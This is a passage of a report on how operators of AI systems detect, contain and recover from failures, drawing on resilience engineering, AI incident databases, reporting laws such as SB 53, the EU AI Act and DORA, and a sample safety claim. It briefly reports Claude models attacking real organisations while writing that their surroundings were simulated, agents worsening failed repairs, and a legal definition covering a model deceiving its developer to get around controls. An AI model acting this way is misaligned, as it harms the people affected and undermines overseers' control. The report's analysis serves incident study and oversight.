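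Suppose the chatbot company's support staff know that the chatbot often quotes an old refund period, and they correct the answer before customers act on it, so the incident log stays empty. A manager who reads only the log might cut the staff who prevent these incidents. People do a lot of this work in AI services. At Microsoft, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in such services.

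Safety-I and Safety-II don't correspond to resistance and resilience. The support staff prevent harm, which is resistance, and a rehearsed rollback after a known fault, which is resilience, would fit into Safety-I. Hollnagel's *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010) defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance, so his definition covers both resistance and resilience.

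### Four abilities and a questionnaire

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities and suggests questions about each. These questions form the Resilience Analysis Grid, which he later renamed the Resilience Assessment Grid.

| Ability | Meaning | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Knowing what to do when something happens, and having the means to do it | How fast can staff respond, and how long can they keep it up? |
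| Monitor | Noticing changes that could soon disrupt the work | How do you know that your indicators are valid? |
| Anticipate | Considering developments further ahead, such as new laws or technology | How many years ahead do you look? |
| Learn | Changing behaviour as a result of experience | Do you study successes as well as failures? |

In the short version, staff rate each ability on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "missing". They should rate how the organisation typically works, not how its latest accident went. This gives four ratings rather than a single score, and Hollnagel doesn't prescribe a balance between them. For a fire brigade, for example, responding well matters more than looking far ahead.

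Three of the abilities affect things that an AI operator can time or count. Monitoring affects how long it takes to detect a failure, responding affects how long it takes to contain it, and learning affects how often it recurs. Anticipation is harder to measure, though dated test plans would show which failures the operator had thought of before they happened.

The grid's main weakness is that people rate themselves. In *Resilience Assessment Grid for facilitating safety consciousness of nuclear power plant personnel*, interviewees believed that written procedures could handle any anomaly, and were reluctant to rely on improvisation. Such staff could sincerely rate their ability to respond as excellent, although they might be the least ready for an event outside the procedures. The researchers changed the questionnaire, and in one version they asked about anomalies that could lead to a severe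 accident. In another, they had operators mainly answer the questions on responding and monitoring, and the safety division mainly answer those on learning and anticipating. Both changes are sensible, but they make the ratings harder to compare with another plant's.

### Whether higher ratings mean better recovery

The evidence for the grid is much more about the questionnaire than about its effect on safety. *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* (2022) describes how researchers adapted it for one department of a Danish public hospital. They wrote questions based on interviews, tested them in two rounds of expert review and a pilot, and revised them until their face and content validity were satisfactory, meaning that the questions appear to measure the right thing and cover the subject. Neither shows that a department with high ratings copes better with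 a crisis, and the study had no other department for comparison.

A wider review, *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, began by noting that the grid was increasingly popular but that its applicability and utility "remain unclear". The reviewers searched three medical and scientific databases in May 2021 to find out how hospitals had used it and with what results.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could rate many departments, wait until each suffered a disruption such as a computer outage, and have people who didn't know the ratings measure how long safe service took to return. The correlation between ratings and recovery would have to be about 0.4 with 25 departments, or 0.2 with 100, to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. To test whether an intervention such as extra drills *causes* better recovery, researchers would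 also have to assign it to departments at random.

Hollnagel's own statements make it less clear what result would count against the theory. In 2010 he wrote that a resilient organisation is also safe, which predicts fewer accidents. But in *RAG*, the epilogue that presents the grid, he writes that one can't measure resilience by counting accidents or incidents. A later chapter, also called *RAG*, adds that an organisation may not always realise its potential when it needs to. Each point is reasonable alone, but together they let a defender explain away any accident at a highly rated hospital, unless someone states beforehand how much better such hospitals should do.

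### Leveson's case for design

The engineer Nancy Leveson co-edited one of the first books on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, but she rejects Safety-II. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) argues that no industry ever practised Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before any outbreak occurs. Safety engineers have long tried to identify hazards, the states of a system that can lead to a loss, and to design systems that avoid them.

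This objection is strong against Hollnagel's summary table, which labels Safety-I "reactive". It is weaker against the full white paper, where Safety-I also includes finding hazards in advance and eliminating or containing them. Leveson and Hollnagel may also have different industries in mind. Leveson takes aviation as her model, and she agrees that health care uses few formal methods of prevention. She also agrees that traditional safety engineering explains accidents as linear chains of events, which is a large part of what Hollnagel objects to. *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (2018), a comment on patient safety, also defends Safety-I, arguing that poor practice in its name is not a good enough reason to dismiss it.

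Leveson's second objection is that "going right" is too vague. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which counts as going right, while releasing more toxic chemicals. Hollnagel had argued that if more things go right, fewer must go wrong, since nothing can succeed and fail at once. That holds only for a fixed number of attempts and a single standard of success. If a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations with 100 harmful errors one year, and 20,000 with 150 the next, successes and failures have both increased. A defender of Safety-II could define "right" as finishing the task without causing any harm on a stated list. But making things go right would then include preventing those harms, as Leveson points out, so the new definition would add little.

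The deeper disagreement is about how much one can learn from success. Leveson thinks one can learn very little from it. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw caused it to give a patient a massive overdose. By the 3/n rule, even 300 treatments without an overdose are compatible with a 1% risk per treatment, and the rule assumes that conditions stay the same. Staff who skip a step and see no harm may conclude that skipping it is safe.

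One of Leveson's real cases shows what each side can contribute. A nurse didn't give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was a new type that required the drug, but nobody had told her, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. The electronic record didn't state whose job it was. An investigation using Leveson's methods identified these causes, but only after the third such event. The nurse had drawn the wrong lesson from past successes, as Leveson would expect. Yet an observer who followed ordinary work on the ward, as Hollnagel recommends, might have noticed that nobody was responsible for the drug. Observing success is useful if the observer asks why the work succeeded and whether that reason will still hold, which can't be learned from a count of successes alone.

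Leveson prefers to remove a hazard altogether. If hospital tubes for oxygen, food and medicine have connectors that don't fit one another, nobody can join the wrong pair. Rules that reduce mistakes are second best, and a way to notice and reverse a wrong connection comes third, although she usually recommends having both prevention and a way to reverse the error. She doesn't deny that people are a source of flexibility, but she sets three conditions for it:

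- They have the information to notice that something is wrong.
- The information reaches them while there is still time to act.
- They have some means of intervening.

At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, trained staff tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, leaving them without power for instruments or controls. The second chatbot company, which needs a month to withdraw its product, fails the third condition no matter how resourceful its staff are. An operator can check all three conditions before any failure, which makes them more useful in a safety claim than a self-rating of "excellent".

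Leveson's evidence for her own approach is also incomplete. She credits it with aviation's very low accident rate and calls early applications in health care "very promising", but she reports no trial that compares hospitals with and without it. Aviation's record is still some evidence against the claim that older methods have stopped working. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), the air traffic version of Hollnagel's white paper, opens by noting that 2012 was the industry's safest year on record.

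Hollnagel and his co-authors answer some of these objections in advance. They call the two views complementary, accept that familiar methods can deal with most adverse events, and warn readers to remain sensitive to the possibility of failure. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a critique of the scientific basis of Safety-II and related theories, also considers how the old and new views might coexist. The practical choice for a company that runs an AI system is therefore where to spend the next hour of staff time, and a known hazard that an engineer can design out should probably come first.

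Writers on AI have mostly sided with Leveson. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that benchmark scores describe a component, and that good components don't establish that the whole system is safe. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) discusses a fatal 2016 crash in which neither a Tesla's Autopilot nor its driver braked for a truck. Federal investigators found that the design had let the driver, who was supposed to be the flexible part of the system, disengage from driving for long periods. Dobbe suggests either making the car able to detect such trucks or limiting the vision system to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

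### Stretching past the planned range

Designers can't remove a hazard that nobody has thought of. When one appears, the outcome depends on graceful extensibility, Woods's term for a system's ability to stretch past its limits instead of collapsing. It does this by finding new capacity before its usual people and equipment are overwhelmed, for instance by borrowing staff, dropping less urgent work or changing how it does the job.

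Timing matters a great deal. Woods uses "capacity for maneuver" for the room a system still has to adapt before it is saturated, meaning that it has nothing left with which to meet new demands. In a simple version, let K be the most work that staff can handle per hour, L the current load and g the hourly growth in load. If extra help takes τ hours to arrive, staff have to call for it while

K − L ≥ g × τ

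Suppose a team can review 200 flagged conversations an hour. It now receives 120 an hour, and that rate rises by 20 every hour. If help takes three hours to arrive, the team must call for it an hour from now to avoid a backlog, when the rate is only 140 and the shift still seems quiet. If it waits until the rate reaches 200, 90 conversations will be waiting when help arrives, and more if the growth speeds up. A monitor that raises an alarm only once a queue forms would therefore be three hours late.

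Woods has described three common patterns of collapse: a system exhausts its capacity, its units work at cross purposes by each doing something sensible that hurts the whole, or its people keep using a method that no longer fits. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's overloaded remote staff and individually cautious cars fit the first two patterns quite well. OpenAI's responders arguably fell into the third when they let the test continue after the June 2026 alert.

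An operator could measure extensibility by running drills at, say, 100%, 150% and 200% of planned load and recording how much safe service remains. A system whose safe service falls from 95% to 80% has stretched, and one that falls to 10% has collapsed. The results apply only to the kind of overload in the drill. They also don't show how much spare capacity is worth paying for, since that capacity looks like waste on an ordinary day.

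### AI agents as first responders

Automation can add capacity, but it can also use up the time people need to adapt. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warns about automation that is "strong and wrong". Such a system acts correctly according to a false picture of the world, and the more authority it has, the more damage it does. The Claude models that attacked real organisations while writing that their surroundings were simulated closely fit this description.

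Woods draws on Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that automated systems could override a crew's attempts to fix a problem, or hide the fact that another automated system was behaving incorrectly. Some systems compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from, and some handed over control late and abruptly. The study shows that a safeguard can make recovery harder, and how, but because all 18 cases were incidents or accidents, it can't show how often the same automation prevented trouble.

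The same question now arises for engineers on call to repair online services. The software developer Boris Tane has proposed that AI agents should respond first, fix what they can and page a person only when they meet something "genuinely novel". He has founded a company on this idea. It is attractive because an agent is available at 3 a.m. and can start at once.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that some teams will do this and that it will often work. He worries about the incident in which the agents don't recognise that they can't fix the problem. They try a repair, make things worse and try again. When people finally join, they have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still acting.

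This is only a prediction, but it depends on just two kinds of failure, and agents have shown both in tests. They rarely noticed and corrected their own mistakes without help, and in one simulation about a quarter of their recoveries from crashed code did harm. People also misjudge novel failures, as OpenAI's staff did, so it is fair to compare agents with tired engineers rather than perfect ones.

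The usual statistics could easily hide the problem. Suppose people take an hour to fix each of 100 incidents, or 100 hours in all. When agents take over, they fix 95 out of 100 in five minutes each but make the other five last 20 hours each. The median repair time falls from 60 minutes to 5, while the total rises to about 108 hours. If the difficult incidents also do more harm per hour, total harm rises even more.

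Hollnagel and colleagues quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation that a designer who automates a job leaves the operator with the tasks the designer couldn't automate. Under Tane's plan, people would see only the hardest incidents and get less practice on easy ones. A company that adopts the plan could limit the damage by having agents page a person after the first failed repair and giving that person one switch that stops all the agents. Both measures are easy to test in a drill.

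### People who receive bad advice

Safety-II depends on people noticing trouble and adjusting to it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, tests how well people do this when an AI gives them wrong advice, by reanalysing five public datasets with 1,074 participants in total.

The chess data come closest to a measurement of recovery. Players chose a move, received AI advice and then made a final choice, 30 times in all. In one condition the AI's advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 trials and 20% of the time after that. Let q₀ be the share of good final moves before the change and qₖ the share in each of K periods after it. The share of performance that players preserved is

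FR = 1 − (1/K) × Σ max(0, 1 − qₖ/q₀)

Players made good final moves in 69.6% of trials just before the change, 20.8% in the first five trials after it and 32.8% in the last five. The later figures are 29.9% and 47.1% of the earlier level, so FR is about 0.385. The players had begun to adapt, but of the 48 whose starting scores were high enough to analyse individually, only four had returned to 90% of their starting score by the end of the ten trials, which is a short time to recover.

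The FR figure combines the loss from no longer having good advice with the loss from being misled by bad advice. Players had good advice before the change, so even someone who ignored the AI afterwards could score lower without having been misled. The other datasets avoid this by comparing people's answers before and after they saw wrong advice.

| Task | Participants | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after it |
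|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The people who diagnosed skin conditions had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. Their smaller loss may reflect expertise, but the tasks also differed. In trip planning, final scores ranged from 21% to 72% between versions of the task, and most of that variation existed before anyone saw the advice. Evaluators who recorded only final answers would have blamed the AI for the difficulty of the task.

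In this report's terms, holding on to a right answer against bad advice is resistance, and only the chess data measure recovery. Stubbornness can also make people reject good advice. In the art task, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Liu therefore recommends reporting performance in both cases, so that a design doesn't look good just because it discourages people from using the AI.

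Training people to know their own limits may not be enough to help them resist wrong advice. In the fifth dataset, 249 people solved logic problems, some after a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial cut the average error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14. But it changed the share of correct answers under wrong advice by −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to 6.0. A moderate benefit is still possible, but a company that relies on users to catch its chatbot's errors should measure whether they do.

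### What to count on an ordinary day

An operator can measure part of this capacity without waiting for a serious failure. The most direct evidence is the errors that staff or users catch, but the raw number is ambiguous. Suppose support staff catch 40 wrong chatbot answers in March and 60 in April. The chatbot may have got worse, or the staff may have become more alert. The company can find out by planting 50 wrong answers each month and making sure that none reaches a customer. If staff catch 25 of them in March and 40 in April, their catch rates are 50% and 80%. Dividing the number of real errors caught by these rates gives an estimated total of 80 in March and 75 in April, so the estimated number that staff missed fell from 40 to 15. These estimates are reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones.

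Near misses should go into a dated log. EUROCONTROL's *The Systemic Potentials Management* explains that when small events are weeks apart, people have usually forgotten the first by the time the second occurs, so they don't see the pattern. Managers shouldn't reward a low count of logged near misses. Leveson cites research from 1976 on schemes that rewarded groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Workers hid minor incidents, so reports fell, but serious accidents increased.

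Spare staff time at the busiest hour is a more useful measure than a monthly average, because a team that is idle for half of every night can still be overloaded every Monday morning and have no spare time to adapt. The operator should compare the spare time with how long it takes to bring in help, as in the formula for capacity for maneuver.

The Australian radiation safety agency's rating sheet, ARPANSA's *Holistic Safety MicroTools*, includes a question on how frequently an organisation tests its ability to respond. An organisation can easily inflate that frequency by repeating the same simple drill. A more informative record would give the share of unannounced drills that ended in a safe state within a stated time, and how many used a scenario new to the responders. Drill organisers could also remove something staff normally rely on, such as the most experienced engineer or the AI agent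 that usually responds first.

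## What incident records and reporting rules show about recovery

Microsoft's engineers could study their failures in detail because they had the company's logs. Outsiders rarely see such logs, so they depend mostly on public collections of AI incidents, which editors and software assemble from news stories, and on reports that developers must file with governments. Both are much better evidence that a failure occurred than of how anyone recovered from it.

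### Three public collections

An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) starts with a published report, usually a news story, that someone submits through a web form. Editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or one already in the database, and write a short summary. Their numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news articles from around the world. In early October 2026, the monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

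The AIAAIC Repository (for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") listed 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*). Its scope is wide enough to include smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which no AI system caused.

The table shows which stages of a failure each collection records. It draws on the AIID's rules, which Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out, and on descriptions of the other two by Agarwal and Nene and by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*

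| Stage | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | One date, usually of the event or first harm | Date of the event or report | Time of occurrence |
| Detection by the operator | No field | No field listed | No field listed |
| Containment | Optional note or attached response | Only within a list of actions taken | Only within a description of responses |
| Restoration | Optional note or attached response | Only within a list of actions taken | Only within a description of responses |
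| Recurrence | Links between similar incidents | No field listed | No field listed |

The AIID publishes a "reporting lag", the time between an incident's date and its first published report, but this can be longer or shorter than the time to detect the incident. Anthropic found its January 2026 intrusion after about seven months and disclosed it about a month later, so the lag was longer. In the hypothetical Monday leak it was shorter, because a customer complained in public four hours before anyone who could act on the leak knew about it.

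Finding out when a failure ended usually means reading the articles attached to the incident record, which may not include the one with that information. The OECD monitor puts articles that focus on responses or updates to past incidents in a separate class, "Complementary Information".

The AIID once seemed closer to recording how long incidents last, because *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) listed both a beginning and an ending date among the database's fields. Those fields may have belonged to one of the optional classification schemes that the database hosts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that editors have applied none of these schemes to the whole database. Agarwal and Nene's proposed standard record has 30 fields, including severity and cause, but only one date.

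The AIID links closely similar incidents as "variants", and these links come closest to measuring recurrence. But an incident is a recurrence only if someone had already declared the failure fixed. Waymo's school-bus violations in Austin could all be variants of one another, though only those after the November 2025 correction could be recurrences.

### Failures that never enter the record

If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power, Atherton and McGregor count this as a near harm, which belongs in the AIID. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't qualify. Their guide also leaves out most service outages, most blocked attacks, and false citations that a lawyer catches before filing a brief. These limits are reasonable for a collection of harms, but they exclude many of the cases in which recovery worked, so nobody can use the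 AIID to estimate what share of failures operators contain in time.

News coverage also under-represents successful recoveries. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that people submit only a very small fraction of these stories to incident databases, almost all in English. A company that repairs a failure before anyone notices has little reason to announce it.

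Long failures are probably also more likely to attract press coverage. Suppose an operator has 90 one-hour failures and 10 that last 100 hours. If the chance of coverage is 0.5% for a short failure and 50% for a long one, we would expect the press to cover about 0.45 short failures and 5 long ones. The operator's average failure lasts 10.9 hours, but the average failure covered by the press lasts about 92 hours. This is the same bias as in Brooker's outage example.

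### Why counts are not rates

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that an incident count mixes three things. One can write it as a product:

N = p × U × q

The number of recorded incidents, N, equals p × U × q, where p is the chance that someone records a harmful event, U is the amount of use and q is the number of harmful events per use. If use triples, journalists become twice as likely to report each event and the number of harmful events per use halves, N still triples (3 × 2 × ½ = 3).

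Writers often treat N as a measure of danger anyway. Booth (2026) cites AIID figures as evidence that AI's potential for harm has become clearer. Those figures rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure is a failure rate, because neither is divided by how much people used the systems.

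Editors' effort also affects the count. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gained 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. In the first period, an editor was searching Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). Atherton describes a cluster of incidents from Kosovo in the second period. Many of the events had happened earlier.

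A single entry can also cover one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one case, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few summarised harm to many people. Entries rose sixfold while estimated cases rose at least 5,000-fold, and neither increase measures how much more dangerous a conversation had become.

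The proposed remedy is to estimate trends in harm and use separately, and to call a question unclassifiable when the evidence is too weak. This is an improvement, but even a reliable estimate of harm per use would not isolate recovery, because harm per use falls both when failures become rarer and when operators stop them sooner.

### A study of reported responses

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what people did after incidents. They took 9,705 entries (1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor) and used one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions each article described as a response. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more entries. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five of 32 labels.

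| Reported response | Share of classified entries, from lowest to highest collection |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Public or official incident reports | 29.2–42.1% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

An entry can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Investigation was the most common single label in all three collections; the legal action figure combines two labels. Denial is probably more common than it looks, because a company's silence rarely leads to a news story.

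The label closest to this report's subject, "Incident Response & Recovery", applied to about 31% of the AIID's entries and 28% of AIAAIC's. It covers both containing harm and restoring service, so it can't show whether a company contained the harm without restoring service. The model also received only the labels' names, without their definitions.

Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their data cannot show whether a response worked, or even whether anyone carried it out. The technology site CNET, for example, told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, and the next month a news story described it as preparing to start again. Some labels are also wrong. An entry about ChatGPT defaming a Norwegian man has a restriction label because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different tool.

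Using one article per entry probably hides many recoveries, because journalists often write the first story before the repair is complete. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data-protection authority, then restored it that spring after correcting several violations. The block appears in an AIID entry and the return of service in an OECD entry, so neither entry alone shows how long the interruption lasted.

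Labelling was fairly consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and 66% of the labels that either of them used were used by both. The overlap between the model and each person was 76% and 81%. All three worked from the model's list of actions, so these figures don't measure whether the list was complete. In a separate check, another model judged 86.7% of 375 listed actions to be faithful to the article.

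Official explanations from the companies responsible are much rarer than reported actions. Popchanovska and colleagues found some response in 1,136 of 1,200 AIID entries, but Richards and colleagues found that editors had tagged official responses in only 48 of 962 incidents. Of the 163 tagged reports, 97% did not meet the definition of an official response that the AIID used at the time, often because they described what victims or legislators did. The few that met it promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned.

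Even a detailed account of an incident response can leave out the last stage, prevention. The AI Incident Database gives the example of Facebook's account of removing a network that manipulated users, including 610 accounts and 156 groups. According to the database's commentary, Facebook described containment and repair but did not explain how it would prevent a recurrence.

### What reporting laws require

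Developers know more about their failures than journalists do, so mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. But the main AI laws cover few failures and require little information about recovery.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Must the report state when harm stopped or service returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
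| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not in the article itself |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Start and end dates, without separate times for each |

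California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event involving frontier models, which are the largest and most capable models: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The fourth can apply before any harm occurs, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot's leak of customers' addresses, even over a month, would almost certainly not meet the definition.

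The developer's report to California must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York receives reports sooner because its deadline is 72 hours, but a report made that early may not include the date of recovery.

EU law counts a wider range of harm as serious, including damage to property and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Sidhu and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. Containing a failure quickly can therefore keep it out of official records as well as the news.

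A European Commission reporting template has fields for the start, detection and end of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the end, which could be when the system was fixed, when the harm stopped or when the harm had been made up for. In the Monday leak, the fix and the end of the harm were 48 hours apart. Two companies that define the end differently could therefore appear to have very different recovery times.

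Companies that sign the EU code of practice must send a final report within 60 days of resolving a serious incident. This makes a record of the resolution more likely, but does not limit how long the company can take to resolve the incident.

None of these deadlines is a standard for recovery. A company could meet California's 15-day deadline by reporting an incident on day 14 and still be causing harm on day 40. That period also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so slow detection doesn't make the report late. If Anthropic's January intrusion had met the definition, the 15 days would have begun in August.

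Article 20 of the AI Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This is closer to a recovery requirement, but the article sets no maximum time and requires no rehearsal. Companies' voluntary policies are often vague too. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half included a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

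These reports may also be of little use to outsiders. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them.

### How banks must prepare for recovery

EU financial law provides an example of a recovery requirement. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have response and recovery plans for their computer systems. Most must test these plans at least once a year. Firms must also keep backups and test whether they can restore data from them.

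For each function, a firm has to set two objectives. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable interruption, and the recovery point objective is the longest period of data the firm can accept losing. If a payment system has a recovery time objective of four hours and a recovery point objective of 15 minutes, staff should restore it within four hours from a copy made no more than 15 minutes before the failure. A yearly drill can show whether staff are able to meet both objectives.

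The same law separately requires the firm to report a major incident through an initial notice, an intermediate report and a final report. The firm states when it detected the incident and when service was restored, and later when it dealt with the root cause. AI regulators could copy this sequence without much difficulty.

Copying the recovery objectives would be harder. They mainly concern interrupted services and lost data, so a bank could meet a four-hour recovery objective for its chatbot even if the chatbot misled customers for a month. An AI version would need to limit the time taken to contain a harmful failure as well as the time taken to restore service. Firms also set most of these objectives themselves, so a regulator would have to check that they were strict enough. A duty to plan and test is not evidence that firms recover faster. Showing that would require comparing their recovery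 times before and after the law.

### Fields that would make recovery measurable

Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template that improves on the Commission's. It records when an incident started, was detected and ended, with each date marked as known, estimated or unknown. It defines the end as the restoration of normal functioning. A common number links a company's first report to later ones, so the company can add the end date when it knows it.

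The proposal still has no separate field for when new harm stopped. A reader who had only the template would see that the Monday leak lasted 55 hours and, at 10 people an hour, would estimate 550 victims. The leak harmed only 70 people because staff switched the chatbot off after seven hours. The same paper's monitoring guidelines recommend recording when signs of harm appeared, worsened and ended, which would supply the missing time.

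Dates alone are also too coarse for fast failures. The leak began, the company learned of it, and it stopped, all on the same Monday, so a report without clock times would show a time to detect of zero days.

The next table adds the missing fields and fills them in for the leak.

| Field | Entry for the Monday leak | What it helps measure |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Monday 9:00 | Start of the time to detect |
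| Detection, and who noticed first | Monday 15:00; a customer | Time to detect: 6 hours |
| End of new harm | Monday 16:00 | Time to contain: 1 hour |
| Return of safe service | Wednesday 16:00 | Time to restore: 48 hours |
| Harm at onset, and harm until containment | 0 people, then 70 | How much a faster response would have helped |
| Release of the declared fix | Wednesday 16:00 | Start of the watch period |
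| Earlier incidents with the same cause or the same harm | None | Recurrence |
| Whether dated test plans included the failure | No | Known or novel |

If the harm is still going on, the company should leave the end blank and report the duration so far. A field for whether victims can recover from the harm would also help. Sidhu and colleagues mention a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that includes such a field, but add that recovery may be hard to judge in a first report.

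For AI agents, much of an incident's timeline could come from logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep records of agents' activity, the tools they used and how the system worked, and give these records to investigators on request. The records are meant to help find causes, but time-stamped activity records would also help establish when a failure began, which an operator often learns only afterwards. Such logs can contain private data, so companies would have to publish the times without the logs.

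Better fields in incident reports would not account for failures that nobody has to report. An operator could also report how many failures it contained before they reached the legal threshold. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. If regulators judged companies by the total, those with good monitoring would look worst because they detect more failures. A fairer comparison would use the share of detected failures that each company contained within an hour of onset, alongside the number that outsiders found first.

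## How a safety claim should state prevention and recovery

When developers make a safety claim to persuade buyers or regulators, they often give a single verdict about future failures, such as "the risk is low". The claim would be more useful if it stated separately how rarely the system fails and how quickly people can stop a failure and repair the damage.

### Why one verdict isn't enough

Claims about prevention and recovery rest on different evidence. A tester can send a chatbot 30,000 prompts in a day and put a tight bound on its failure rate, but a company that runs one unannounced recovery drill a month has only twelve results after a year. If the company multiplies the failure rate by a figure from the drills to estimate harm, the estimate is no more reliable than the drill figure, though it may look as precise as the failure rate.

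Prevention and recovery fail for different reasons. A new trick can defeat a chatbot's filters without affecting the staff, off switch and backups used for recovery. Recovery can get worse without any change to the model, for example when the only engineer who knows how to restore the database leaves.

Prevention can improve while recovery gets worse. Suppose an agent fails ten times a year and staff take four hours to detect and contain each failure, for a total of 40 hours of harmful failure. A new version fails half as often, so the company stops reading its logs every day, and the average failure now lasts 20 hours. The total rises to 100 hours a year, even though there are only five failures.

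Separate claims about prevention and recovery may not be independent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse preventive control and recovery separately for civilisation-wide disasters, but warn that both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. The same can happen within one company. Suppose prevention fails in 1% of attacks, and recovery normally fails in 10% of the cases that get through. If the two are independent, both fail in 0.1% of attacks. But if half of the prevention failures come from a cloud outage that also disables the alarms, both fail in 0.55%, more than five times as often. A developer therefore also needs to state the assumptions that connect the two claims.

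### A two-part claim for an invented agent

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle two million customer conversations a year. The agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds of up to $100. The shop could make the following claim.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claim covers version 7.2 of the agent with its filters, tools and support staff. A failure is a conversation in which the agent reveals another customer's data or issues a refund that shop policy forbids. | Dated list of versions and permissions |
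| Prevention, ordinary use | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations contain a failure. | Reviewers found none in 30,000 randomly chosen conversations |
| Prevention, new attacks | A new family of attack has less than a 23% chance of working. | None of 12 withheld families worked |
| Recovery, containment | If a fault or trick causes repeated failures, staff stop them within four hours of onset in at least 80% of cases. | Staff met the limit in all 14 unannounced drills, each with a fault they had not seen |
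| Recovery, repair | Safe service returns within two working days, and the shop corrects wrong refunds within a week. The shop can't undo a leak. | Timed repairs in the same drills |
| Assumption | The database gives the agent at most 1,000 customer records an hour. | Load test of the limit |
| Assumption | The alarms and the off switch work when the agent's cloud provider is down. | Two of the drills |
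| Assumption | Support staff can take over when the agent is off. | Drill at the busiest hour of the week |
| Expiry | The prevention claims lapse when the model, filters or tools change. The recovery claims lapse when those, the on-call team or a key supplier change. | Change log |

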